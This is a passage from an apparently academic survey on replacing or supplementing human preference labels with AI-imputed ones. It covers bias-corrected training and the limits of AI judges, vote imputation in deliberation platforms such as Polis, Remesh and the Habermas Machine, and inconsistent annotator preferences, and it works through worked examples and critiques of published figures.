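| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

On FiFA, corrected training matched the result of using four times as many human labels. On HPDv2, there was little to gain, since quadrupling the human labels changed the scores by at most 0.05. Correction also made it safer to use many AI labels. With about 1,200 human labels on FiFA, the results of uncorrected training got worse as the number of AI-labelled pairs grew from 8,000 to 98,000, while those of corrected training stayed nearly level.

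The SD1.5 result on FiFA is hard to explain. CLIP, an older image model, agreed with people on only about half of the pairs, no better than chance, while Qwen agreed on about 80 percent. Yet corrected training scored 21.90 with CLIP's labels and 21.91 with Qwen's. Both scores were higher than with the human labels alone, so something other than the information in the imputed labels must have produced at least part of the gain. The SDXL results matched the theory, with no gain over human labels from CLIP and a clear one from Qwen.

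### Accepting some bias

Each training step follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model reduces the loss fastest. ABC-Align combines three gradients, which correspond to the three losses above:

$$\hat g = g_n^f + a\,\big(g_n - g_n^f\big) + b\,\big(g_N^f - g_n^f\big)$$

With $a = 1$, the mixture is the correction already described, with $b$ as λ. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, it uses only the imputed labels on the unaudited pairs. If the imputed labels introduce a bias of $B$, the mixture has a bias of $(1-a)B$, and $b$ affects only the noise.

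Frankel and colleagues prove that as long as $a = 1$, no number of imputed labels can bring the variance below

$$\frac{S}{n}, \qquad S = \sigma^2 - \frac{C^2}{\sigma_f^2} = \sigma^2\,(1-\rho^2)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the variances of the gradients from one human label and one imputed label, $C$ is the covariance of these gradients on the same pair, and $\rho$ is their correlation. $S$ is the variation in the human-label gradients that imputed labels cannot predict. Only human labels provide information about it, so the floor depends on $n$ alone. The floor disappears only if the two gradients are perfectly correlated.

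Giving up unbiasedness gets below the floor. With unlimited imputed labels, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

The formula weighs two imperfect estimates, an unbiased one with variance $S/n$ and a biased one with squared error $B^2$. For $B^2 = 0.01$ and $S = 1$, it gives:

| Human labels | Best weight $a^*$ | Squared error, unbiased correction | Squared error, imputed labels only | Squared error, best mixture |
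|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 | 0.0009 |

With 50 human labels, the mixture's error is a third of the unbiased correction's. With 1,000, its error is only 9 percent lower, so accepting bias helps mainly when human labels are very scarce.

Squared error gives bias and noise equal weight, which is questionable for preference training. At $a = 0.33$, two thirds of the imputed labels' bias remains, and the policy can greatly magnify even a small bias, as the earlier example of answer length showed. Noise averages out if every step draws fresh human labels, as the convergence proof assumes, but bias shifts every step in the same direction. If a developer reuses the same 50 labels throughout, noise averages out less, which strengthens the case for accepting bias. Frankel and colleagues describe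 a variant that gradually removes the bias during training.

The developer doesn't know $B$ and has to estimate it from the same few human labels. Squaring the difference between the human and imputed gradients would count noise as bias. Frankel and colleagues therefore split the audited pairs in half, measure the difference in each half, and multiply the two results, because independent noise cancels on average in a product. They use this idea to adjust $a$ and $b$ during training. With 50 labels in the example above, though, the noise is larger than the bias being estimated, so the chosen weights could be far from the best ones.

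Most of the experiments again used random reversals in place of real errors in imputed labels. In one, 1 percent of nearly 80,000 pairs had human labels, and 20 percent of the other labels were reversed. A reward model trained with ABC-Align was right on 77 percent of held-out pairs, compared with 70 percent for an unbiased correction called PP-SSL and 64 percent for human labels alone. In a DPO test with 5 percent of the true labels, the corresponding figures were 72, 69 and 64 percent, but the labels treated as true came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had produced them. ABC-Align also led by 1.5 to 2 points on school mathematics, where a program checked the answers and no preferences were involved.

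A more realistic test used actual reward models as the source of imputed labels, with human labels on 5 percent of pairs:

| Source of imputed labels | Its agreement with people | Human labels only | Uncorrected mixture | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
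| Untrained model | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best in every row of the table, but two results limit what we can conclude from that. The method gained 5 points over human labels alone when it used labels from an untrained model, which contain no information about preferences and should not have helped. In the top row, the model that supplied the labels was right 82 percent of the time, while the model trained on them was right 76 percent of the time. A developer who only wanted to predict preferences would therefore get better results by using the first model directly.

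### How many human labels a judge can replace

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how far such corrections can go when an AI judge helps to estimate another model's performance. Their proof covers every unbiased estimate that combines a random set of true yes-or-no scores with any number of scores from a judge. The judge can make each true label count as at most

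$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between its scores and the true ones. This has the same form as the floor in ABC-Align, because $\sigma^2/S$ equals $1/(1-\rho^2)$ as well. Dorner and colleagues then prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge is right no more often than the model it judges. In that case $\tau$ cannot exceed 2, so a developer who needs 1,000 human labels for a given precision will still need at least 500.

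An example shows why the limit is so low. Suppose a model answers correctly 90 percent of the time, and its judge is right about 90 percent of the good answers and 90 percent of the bad ones. Of 1,000 answers, the judge correctly rejects 90 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly rejects 90 of the 900 good ones. Half of its rejections are mistakes, and identifying them requires true labels. In this case $\tau$ is 1.64. If the judge erred on only 2 percent of answers, $\tau$ would be 5.2. In general, the limit is $2/\varepsilon$ for a judge that makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model.

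The theorem's condition often fails for pairwise comparisons, since a model that wins half of its comparisons has a score of 50 percent and most judges are right more often than that. The formula for $\tau$ still applies. If people favour each side equally often and the labeller's errors are equally likely in either direction, $\rho$ is twice the agreement rate minus one:

| Agreement with human labels | What one human label counts as |
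|---|---|
| 60% | 1.04 |
| 70% | 1.19 |
| 80% | 1.56 |
| 85% | 1.96 |
| 90% | 2.78 |
| 95% | 5.26 |

Many of the imputed labels tested earlier matched people's choices 60 to 70 percent of the time. At that rate, they would save less than a fifth of the human labels. Better models can't always raise the match rate. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, a model that always predicts the majority choice still matches an individual vote only 70 percent of the time.

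Empirical results are consistent with the theory. In chatbot comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge, Dorner and colleagues estimated that $\tau$ was below 2 for every model. They report that the gain rarely exceeded 50 percent in earlier applications. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that the advantage over human labels alone is clearest when the true rate is near one half and grows with the judge's accuracy.

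Agreement alone can also be misleading. If 90 percent of answers are good, a judge that passes a random 90 percent without reading them agrees with the true scores 82 percent of the time. Its scores are unbiased on average, but they don't help distinguish good answers from bad ones. And if a judge agrees with people 85 percent of the time, its estimate for a given model could be wrong by up to 15 points in either direction.

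The factor-of-two limit applies to unbiased estimates of a model's score. It does not directly limit how good a policy trained on imputed labels can be. A developer who accepts some bias, as in ABC-Align, can exceed it. The limit also doesn't hold where judging is much easier than answering, as when a judge only has to check whether a reply is in the requested language.

Subtracting a known bias, such as a preference for length, without an audit can make a judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) gives an example from a dataset with seven answers per prompt, where the reference ranking itself favoured longer answers. Correcting the judge for length lowered its success at finding the top two from 58 to 52 percent. An audit can separate a judge's excess preference for length from the preference that people share, but the result may not carry over to another model's answers.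 *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that one calibration may not suit all the models in a comparison. The same should apply to a policy whose answers change during training.

### Sending some pairs to people

A developer can concentrate human effort on the pairs on which a model is unsure. *Trust or Escalate* turns this into a procedure that guarantees a level of agreement with people. The developer chooses that level, accepts the AI judge's verdict only where its confidence is high enough to meet it, and escalates the rest. To estimate confidence, the method has the judge imitate several annotators and measures how often the imitations agree.

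The guarantee covers average agreement on the accepted pairs. A developer who asks for 90 percent agreement could still get labels in which all the remaining errors favour longer answers. No person goes on to check those errors, as with the confidence threshold in self-training.

Routing only the hard pairs to people also conflicts with auditing, because the developer then learns little about errors on the easy ones. The developer can fix this by also sending people a random sample of the easy pairs at a known rate, so that every pair has a chance of being checked. Suppose a model is unsure about 2,000 of 10,000 pairs. People judge all 2,000 and a random 400 of the other 8,000, for a total of 2,400 judgments. Each of the 400 stands for 20 pairs, so if 24 of them have errors, the estimate for the 8,000 is about 480 errors.

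Dong and colleagues work out the best rates for collecting each kind of label in settings like their content-moderation example, where the cheap label is a moderator's choice between two AI assessments and the expensive one is a full investigation. The best plan may combine both, depending on how much information each adds for its price. But the share of expensive labels must stay above zero, because without them the estimate may converge on the wrong value however many cheap labels the developer buys.

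### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

A developer may still want to stop collecting human labels for a given kind of pair. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for this decision. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen examples, and for preferences it works like this:

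1. Leave out one person. On each pair, count how many of the others agree with that person and how many agree with the model.
2. Compute the share of pairs on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract an allowance $\varepsilon$ from the person's share, because human labels cost more. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the result.
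4. Repeat for every person, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Accept the model if it wins against at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of the datasets with at least one prompting method.

The verdict can depend heavily on the allowance $\varepsilon$. Suppose that on 100 pairs the model does better than each of three people 10 times, does worse 12 times and ties 78 times. It beats all three and passes with an allowance of 0.15, but beats none of them with 0.10. A developer should therefore fix the allowance before seeing the results.

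The test can also be too easy to pass. If people's choices on a set of pairs are no more consistent than coin tosses, a coin will usually pass at $\varepsilon = 0.15$, because it predicts other people's choices as well as any person does. Passing then shows only that the pairs are contested or the instructions are unclear.

The test also compares the model with one person at a time, but a developer who adopts the model replaces all the human annotators with it. If three people are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. Three copies of an equally accurate model make the same mistakes, so their majority is still right only 80 percent of the time. A model can therefore pass the test even if all its errors are biased in the same direction, which is the pattern that does the most harm in training.

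### Conditions for leaving out human labels

These conditions can justify leaving human labels out of the bulk of a dataset, though not out of the audit:

- *Sampling.* The developer drew the audited pairs at random from the pairs that need labels, or knows each pair's chance of selection, and no chance was zero.
- *Separation.* The imputing model never trained on the audited labels.
- *Currency.* The audited answers come from the current policy. A new round of training calls for a new audit.
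- *People.* The annotators resemble the people whose preferences the labels are meant to represent, and the audit has enough judgments from each important group to report its error rate separately.
- *Direction of errors.* Disagreements between the model and people don't lean towards a feature that the policy can easily produce. Among 100 disagreements, chance alone would rarely put more than 60 on the side of the longer answer. GPT-4o's 248 out of 419, in the long-answer data described earlier, fails this check.
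- *Replacement.* The model passes the alternative annotator test with an allowance fixed in advance, on pairs where people agree with one another clearly more often than chance.
- *Benefit.* Training on the corrected mixture beats training on the audited human labels alone, according to people who compare the two policies' answers.

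## Public consultations that fill in missing votes

Large online consultations leave many votes missing because thousands of participants submit hundreds of proposals, and nobody has time to vote on them all. When software fills in the missing votes, the imputed preferences can affect what a government or an AI developer takes to be the public's view.

### How Polis and Remesh fill the gaps

Polis is an open-source platform that helped Taiwan decide how to regulate Uber. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe what the software does with the votes:

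1. Make a table with participants in rows and statements in columns. Record agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0.
2. Fill each empty cell with the average of the votes cast on that statement, and drop participants with fewer than seven votes.
3. Reduce the table to a two-dimensional map with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which participants differ most.
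4. Divide the people on the map into between two and five opinion groups.

If 60 percent of voters agree with a statement and 40 percent disagree, everyone who hasn't voted on it gets the average vote, 0.2. This is very crude, because it ignores everything known about the person, but it is fairly harmless to the map. Principal component analysis first subtracts each column's average, so an imputed cell becomes zero and doesn't pull the participant in any direction. But people who cast few votes end up near the centre and look more moderate than they are.

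Polis compensates for missing votes by multiplying a participant's distance from the centre by $\sqrt{C/C_p}$, where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ the number that the participant voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements moves twice as far out. If the other 75 votes would have followed the same pattern, the right position is four times as far out, so this person still looks too moderate. But Polis tends to show people the most divisive statements early. If those 25 statements contained all the disagreement, the original position was already right and the correction moves the person too far out. Small and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their treatment of missing data "somewhat ad hoc".

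Remesh, a commercial platform that the United Nations has used in peace-building, predicts individual votes. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, give the core of its method. The chance that participant $i$ supports proposal $j$ is

$$\sigma\big(u_i \cdot W^{\top} e_j\big)$$

where $e_j$ is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the proposal's text, $W$ is a learned table that condenses this list into a few factors, and $u_i$ contains the participant's learned weights on those factors. In ordinary factorization, a proposal's factors come only from the votes on it. Here they come from its text, so the method can predict votes on a proposal that nobody has voted on yet.

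The drawback is that similar texts tend to get similar predictions, even though people can react to them very differently. In the Uber consultation, opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that taxi service could improve.

### From a consultation to a model's principles

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used Polis to collect public input for training a language model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 US adults, who submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. Moderation reduced the statements to 275. Even if every vote was on one of those, the votes covered only 14 percent of the possible pairs of participant and statement.

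Imputed votes entered at one step, the grouping of participants. The team used Polis's standard method, which produced two groups. It then scored each statement by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated share of each group that agrees:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s), \qquad P(\text{agree} \mid g, s) = \frac{1 + N_{\text{agree}}}{2 + N}$$

In Polis's formula, $N$ counts only the votes that members of group $g$ actually cast on the statement, not the averages that filled the empty cells. The 1 and the 2 add two imaginary votes per group, one for the statement and one against, to stop a statement with few votes from scoring too high. A statement scores 0.69 if four people in each group vote on it and all agree with it, and 0.73 if five do.

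Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. If the two groups agree equally, a statement needs about 85 percent agreement in each group to reach that score.

How participants are grouped can decide whether a statement passes. If 90 percent of participants agree with a statement and the 10 percent who disagree form one of the two groups, the score is close to zero. If the software instead spreads the dissenters evenly across both groups, each group shows 90 percent agreement and the statement passes with 0.81. Filling gaps with averages makes this mistake more likely when members of a minority cast few votes, because they then sit close to the centre of the map. When the two groups are equal in size, the grouping can change the result only for statements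 with overall agreement between about 85 and 86 percent.

Huang and colleagues published the votes, so anyone could fill the gaps in a different way, repeat the grouping and see which principles change.

For training, the team reworded the statements as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". A language model then used these instructions to choose between pairs of answers. Participants never compared the answers themselves, so the training labels were AI feedback guided by the public's principles.

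The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well at mathematics and general knowledge. But its answers to opinion polls were 2 to 3 points less representative of Americans at every point on the political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well the model followed the public's principles. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* has since adapted the procedure for open models, keeping the grouping step.

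### How imputed votes distort the overall result

Lequeu and colleagues tested what happens to the overall picture of opinion when software predicts every missing vote. Their benchmark, from September 2026, covers 14 consultations: seven from Polis, three from Remesh and four from Make.org, another consultation platform. A German consultation on taxation has 25 proposals, and more than half of its vote table is filled. One on the future of Europe has 54,421 participants and 4,366 proposals in 22 languages, and only 0.4 percent of its table is filled.

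They held out 15 percent of the votes for testing and compared seven methods. Two of these were versions of collaborative filtering, one that looks for similar participants and one that looks for similar proposals.

| Method | Basis for an imputed vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering (two versions) | Votes by similar participants, or on proposals with similar votes | Accurate, but worst on most measures of distortion |
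| Nearest neighbour | The participant's vote on the proposal with the most similar text | Less accurate, but among the better methods on approval rates |
| Factorization | Factors learned from votes | Smallest distortion of group opinion |
| Remesh's method | Factors computed from text | Best overall balance |
| Graph neural network | The network of participants and proposals | Most accurate, but fifth or sixth on distortion |
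| Language model | A list of the participant's known votes | Too costly to run on more than three consultations |

Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of two figures: the share of approvals that the method predicts correctly and the share of rejections. Three further measures describe the overall picture:

- *Approval-rate hit ratio.* For each proposal, the votes cast give a 95 percent confidence interval for its approval rate. If 80 of 100 voters approve, the interval runs from 71 to 87 percent. The hit ratio is the share of proposals whose approval rate in the completed table falls inside the interval.
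- *Consensus distortion.* For each proposal, this takes the participant group whose approval rate the predictions change most and records the change in percentage points. The final figure is the average over proposals.
- *Community stability.* An algorithm groups participants by their votes before and after imputation. A score of 100 means that the groups are identical, and 0 means that they match no better than chance.

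Accuracy barely predicted whether approval rates stayed plausible. Across all combinations of method and consultation, it explained 5 percent of the variation in the hit ratio ($R^2 = 0.05$), 14 percent in community stability and 13 percent in distortion between political groups. No method reached a hit ratio of 95 percent on any consultation. The lowest average distortion was 21.7 points, and the best average stability score was 22.9.

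Two methods of predicting missing votes can have the same balanced accuracy but produce different approval rates. Suppose 80 of 100 people approve of a proposal. A method that correctly predicts 90 percent of approvals and 60 percent of rejections counts 72 actual approvals and 8 rejections mistaken for approvals, which gives the correct approval rate of 80 percent. A method that correctly predicts 60 percent of approvals and 90 percent of rejections counts 48 and 2, which gives 50 percent. Both methods have a balanced accuracy of 75 percent.

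Lequeu and colleagues also compute fairness measures, such as accuracy for the worst-served demographic group. These measures can miss a serious distortion. If one group supports a proposal and another opposes it, a method that predicts 50 percent support in both groups treats them equally but erases their disagreement.

Some of the failure may come from rounding, because the benchmark records each imputed vote as support or opposition even when the prediction is uncertain. As with annotators' labels, recording each person's most likely choice can turn a 60 percent majority into near-unanimity. Adding up the predicted probabilities instead would keep the estimate near 60 percent. Polis's averages have the same advantage, but they were not among the seven methods.

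The hit ratio is also reliable only if the people who voted on a proposal are typical of all participants. If a platform chooses which proposals each person sees, or people skip some, a method could predict every missing vote correctly and its estimate could still fall outside the interval.

The distortion figure of 21.7 points is also less certain than it looks. It comes from the three consultations that recorded participants' demographics, and two of them average about six votes per proposal. Holding out 15 percent of votes leaves, on average, less than one vote per proposal for the test. Even if the calculation kept only the proposals with the most held-out votes, a group's approval rate probably depended on a handful of people. With four votes, one wrong prediction can move the rate by 25 points.

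Community stability can't be checked against held-out votes in the same way. A low stability score means that the groups depend heavily on how the gaps are filled, which matters to any platform that reports them. It doesn't necessarily mean that imputation destroyed real communities, because the groups found before imputation come from a mostly empty table and may partly reflect which proposals people happened to see.

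More votes per participant improved accuracy and reduced distortion between groups, but the hit ratio and community stability hardly changed. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that some of the problems come from the methods rather than the shortage of votes.

Imputation can, however, improve an estimate of overall opinion when the real votes come from a random sample. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes an experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election in which volunteers chose between pairs of policies from a set of 67. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted others. Adding these predictions to a random sample of participants gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. A platform could also use an audit sample of votes to correct its predictions.

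### Predicted ballots followed by real ones

The Habermas Machine, developed at Google DeepMind, uses imputed preferences to decide what people get to vote on. It helps small groups find a statement they can all accept. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure:

1. Each participant writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
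2. A language model writes many candidate statements for the group, for example 32.
3. A reward model reads each participant's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates two at a time and can resolve cycles, combines the predicted rankings.
5. Participants see the leading candidates, rank them and write critiques of the winner.
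6. The system revises the statement in light of the critiques, and participants vote again.

Participants preferred the results to statements by human mediators. The researchers tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed the most. A reward model trained on participants' own rankings worked better than a much larger general-purpose language model, which suggests that strict imputation can beat AI feedback when the task is this specific.

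Real votes limit the damage from wrong predictions because people can reject a poor statement, but they can't choose a statement that the simulated election has already eliminated. If the reward model wrongly predicts the preferences of one person in a group of five, that person's favourite may never appear. Tessler and colleagues warn that this could happen more often to people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to express their views. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings.

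The real rankings are also a biased measure of the reward model's accuracy, because they cover only candidates that the model predicted people would like. Occasionally adding a randomly chosen candidate to those shown would reveal how often the model eliminates statements that people want.

On average, the system's first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to how many participants held them. After the critiques, its statements gave minority views more weight than that. These results come from groups of up to five, and it would be harder to check whether a statement reflects what participants wrote in larger groups.

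### Systems in which people need not vote

On Habermolt, a public website, an AI agent can take part in a whole deliberation while its user is away. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent interviews the user and stores what it learns as a text profile. It can then join discussions, write an opinion in the user's name and rank the candidate statements. The Schulze method determines the winner from the agents' rankings. Users can correct anything their agents produce, but the site calculates the result without waiting for them to do so.

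Agents wrote more similar opinions when they used stored profiles than when they interviewed the user on the topic. On a scale where 1 means that two texts are nearly identical in content, average similarity within a discussion was 0.745 with stored profiles and 0.649 with topic interviews, although only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer profiles did not make opinions more distinctive. The opinions may therefore reflect the language model's own views where it has too little information about the user.

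Habermolt also imputes rankings in a simpler way. When an agent adds a statement, the software places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until that agent reconsiders. Low and colleagues call this "an unbiased starting position", but it favours statements that are already popular. If 35 of 50 agents rank a statement in their top half, that statement beats any new one by 35 to 15 before those agents have read the new one.

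Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Low and colleagues found that the site's procedure produced more representative statements than nine alternatives, but two AI models judged this from the agents' opinions and profiles, without asking the users.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes using imputed ballots every time an AI system answers. A language model writes several possible answers, a jury of personalised reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. Each juror is a weighted mixture of shared reward functions, as in LoRe. To keep up with changing values, developers periodically collect a few comparisons from new people and fit those people's weights, leaving the shared functions fixed.

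Freedman tested the idea on simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She assigned each century a mix of weights on six moral concerns, such as care, equality and respect for authority, and generated the jurors' choices from those weights. The fitted models ranked 86 to 91 percent of answer pairs in the same order as the jurors' true weights did. Real people would probably be harder to predict, because the simulated jurors weighed only the six concerns that the models used.

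The test is more informative about the choice of voting rule. Juries from a single century picked the same answer under all four rules in seven of nine cases, but mixed juries did so on only one question in three. On a question about marriage, the mixed jury most often chose one answer under plurality voting and instant runoff, and another under the Borda and Copeland rules. When people really disagree, a developer who could predict their rankings perfectly would still have to choose a voting rule.

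Freedman also proves a bound on how far a jury's values can drift from the population's. If values change by at most $\delta$ per period and the jury includes people from the last $\omega$ periods, then

$$\text{distance} \;\le\; \text{estimation error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}$$

A longer window includes more jurors, which reduces sampling error, but their views are older. With a window of five periods, the last term is $2\delta$. The reward functions are fixed, so if people start to care about something those functions leave out, new weights can't represent it, and the bound doesn't include the resulting error.

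### Choosing what to ask instead

Organisers can avoid imputation by choosing carefully which proposals each person sees. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) treat choosing a few statements to represent a consultation as an election. If 51 percent of people support one set of statements and 49 percent support another, picking the most popular statements may leave the 49 percent with none.

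The basic standard is justified representation. If $n$ people take part and the organisers choose $k$ statements, in any group of at least $n/k$ people who all approve of the same statement, at least one person must approve of a chosen statement. With 1,000 participants and 10 chosen statements, this protects such groups of 100 or more. A stronger version guarantees more representation to larger groups.

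To meet these standards, the method looks for a set of statements $W$ with a high score on

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{a_i}\right)$$

where $a_i$ is the number of statements in $W$ that person $i$ approves of, and a person who approves of none contributes zero. A first approved statement adds 1 to a person's total, but a tenth adds only 0.1, so the score rises most when the set includes something for people who have nothing yet.

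In its basic form, the method shows each new participant all the statements in the current set plus several challengers. When a challenger would raise the score by enough, it replaces the statement whose removal lowers the score least. Because each participant votes on the whole current set, the software can estimate the effect of adding a challenger without guessing any votes, but it must assume that participants arrive as a random sample of the population.

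Adapting the questions to earlier votes can greatly reduce the number of participants needed. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for some numbers of chosen statements, this number grows at least as fast as $m^{11}$ if all the questions are fixed in advance, where $m$ is the total number of statements. With the adaptive method, it grows only slightly faster than $m$.

The guarantee still requires an unrealistic number of people. For 5 statements chosen from 100, with 20 votes per person and 95 percent certainty, the proof's bound is about 2.2 billion participants. If the guarantee protects only groups twice as large, the bound falls to about 6.5 million. These are worst-case figures, and the method may need far fewer people in practice.

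Halpern and colleagues therefore tested a more efficient version on 13 Polis consultations with between 87 and 1,000 simulated voters, each casting 20 votes. In 83 percent of cases, the statements it chose met a condition that guarantees the stronger standard. The most approved statements failed that condition in 38 percent of cases, even when they were chosen with access to every vote.

The simulation required each person's vote on any statement the method might show, but the real vote tables were mostly empty, so Halpern and colleagues filled them by factorization. A live consultation wouldn't need this step, but because of it, the test measures how well the method represents voters whose votes are partly imputed. The imputed votes come from a few shared factors, so these voters probably fall into neater groups than real ones, which could make them easier to represent.

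The method requires the platform to control which statements people see, and its guarantee doesn't cover statements that arrive too late for enough people to vote on them. Halpern and colleagues suggest setting a deadline for submissions.

A consultation in which people vote on every proposal would be a better test. The German consultation on taxation had 25 proposals, only five more than each simulated voter judged. If a few hundred people voted on all 25, researchers could hide some of the votes, run the adaptive method and the imputation methods, and compare the results with the complete human ballots.

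## Whether an imputed preference counts as human feedback

A household that leaves the income question blank on a census form still has an income, which imputation can estimate. Preferences may be different, because someone who has never compared two answers may have no view of them until a developer asks, and may give the opposite view a week later. This raises the questions of whether there was a preference to impute and who may speak for a person who did not state one.

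### Answers without a settled preference

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues barely correlated. Many seemed to have no stable opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that preference data for AI contain many non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no real opinion on the question. They distinguish these from constructed preferences, which people form as they answer from whatever comes to mind, and from artifacts, which occur when people misread the task. Their main test is consistency: a person with a genuine preference should give the same answer when asked again, or when the wording or order changes. But annotators can pass this test while answering different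 questions, for example if one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting.

In the PRISM dataset, where people score answers on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases of the same person scoring nearly identical material twice. The two scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 cases, or 20 percent. In 44 of those, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, including one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello". They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.

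The 25 cases are 57 percent of the 44, but the researchers had picked the 44 for being inconsistent, so this is not the share of non-attitudes in PRISM. They also inferred that no preference existed because the content was trivial. The way PRISM collected scores could also explain the inconsistency. Participants scored several models' answers side by side, so the same greeting might get a higher score when the other answers were worse.

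In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. When two prompts differed only in wording, 16.7 percent of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. This evidence comes from three pairs of prompts, and a single researcher decided that the prompts in each pair were equivalent.

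Ghafouri and colleagues then tested how inconsistent annotators affect group verdicts. For each annotator, they measured how much ratings varied within a theme such as self-harm, compared with random sets of that annotator's ratings. They split the annotators at the median of this measure, drew panels of five, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Their main finding is that removing the inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13 points.

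The details point to smaller effects. Panels drawn only from the consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, so removing the inconsistent half changed about 11 percent of verdicts. Panels drawn only from the inconsistent half differed on 11 prompts. The headline figure seems to add the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7 percent. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves. Dropping one of two equal halves moves the overall average by half the gap, or 6.6 points.

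The annotators who were removed probably had real preferences too. Suppose one annotator gives every prompt about self-harm a 90 and uses a different fixed rating for each other theme. Another gives 10 to a question about preventing self-harm and 100 to a request for instructions, and makes similar distinctions within other themes. The first will look very consistent and the second no better than random, although the second is reading more carefully. This could explain why the "consistent" annotators rated prompts as more harmful on average, if many of them condemned whole topics. A comparison with random splits of the annotators would also help, because PluriHarms deliberately includes contested prompts, on which almost any change of panel can flip the verdict.

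Repeated questions are still worth asking before imputing anything, because they limit how well any method could do. Suppose people make the same choice on 70 percent of repeated pairs. If a person leans the same amount on every pair and chooses the favoured answer with probability $p$, then

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.7, \qquad p \approx 0.82$$

A perfect method could then match 82 percent of choices. But the 70 percent figure would also arise if people held firm views on 40 percent of pairs and chose at random on the other 60 percent. No method could then match more than 70 percent of choices, and most of the imputed labels would record preferences nobody has.

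A weak lean and a coin toss call for different labels. A weak lean is a real preference that a probability can describe. A coin toss should be labeled 50 percent or left blank, because picking a winner invents a preference. Repeating the question once can't distinguish the two cases, but repeating it several times can. The added cost is modest in an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, where repeating 5 percent of 10,000 annotations adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

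### When working conditions shape the judgment

An annotator can also be consistent for the wrong reason. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that sustained strain may shift annotators' preferences, particularly toward answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators who see violent material all day, and nobody has shown that strain changes how people compare AI answers.

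Their arithmetic shows why it would matter. Let $p_0$ be the usual chance of choosing the more comforting answer, $f$ the share of judgments that people make under strain, and $\delta$ the change that strain causes. The recorded preference is

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

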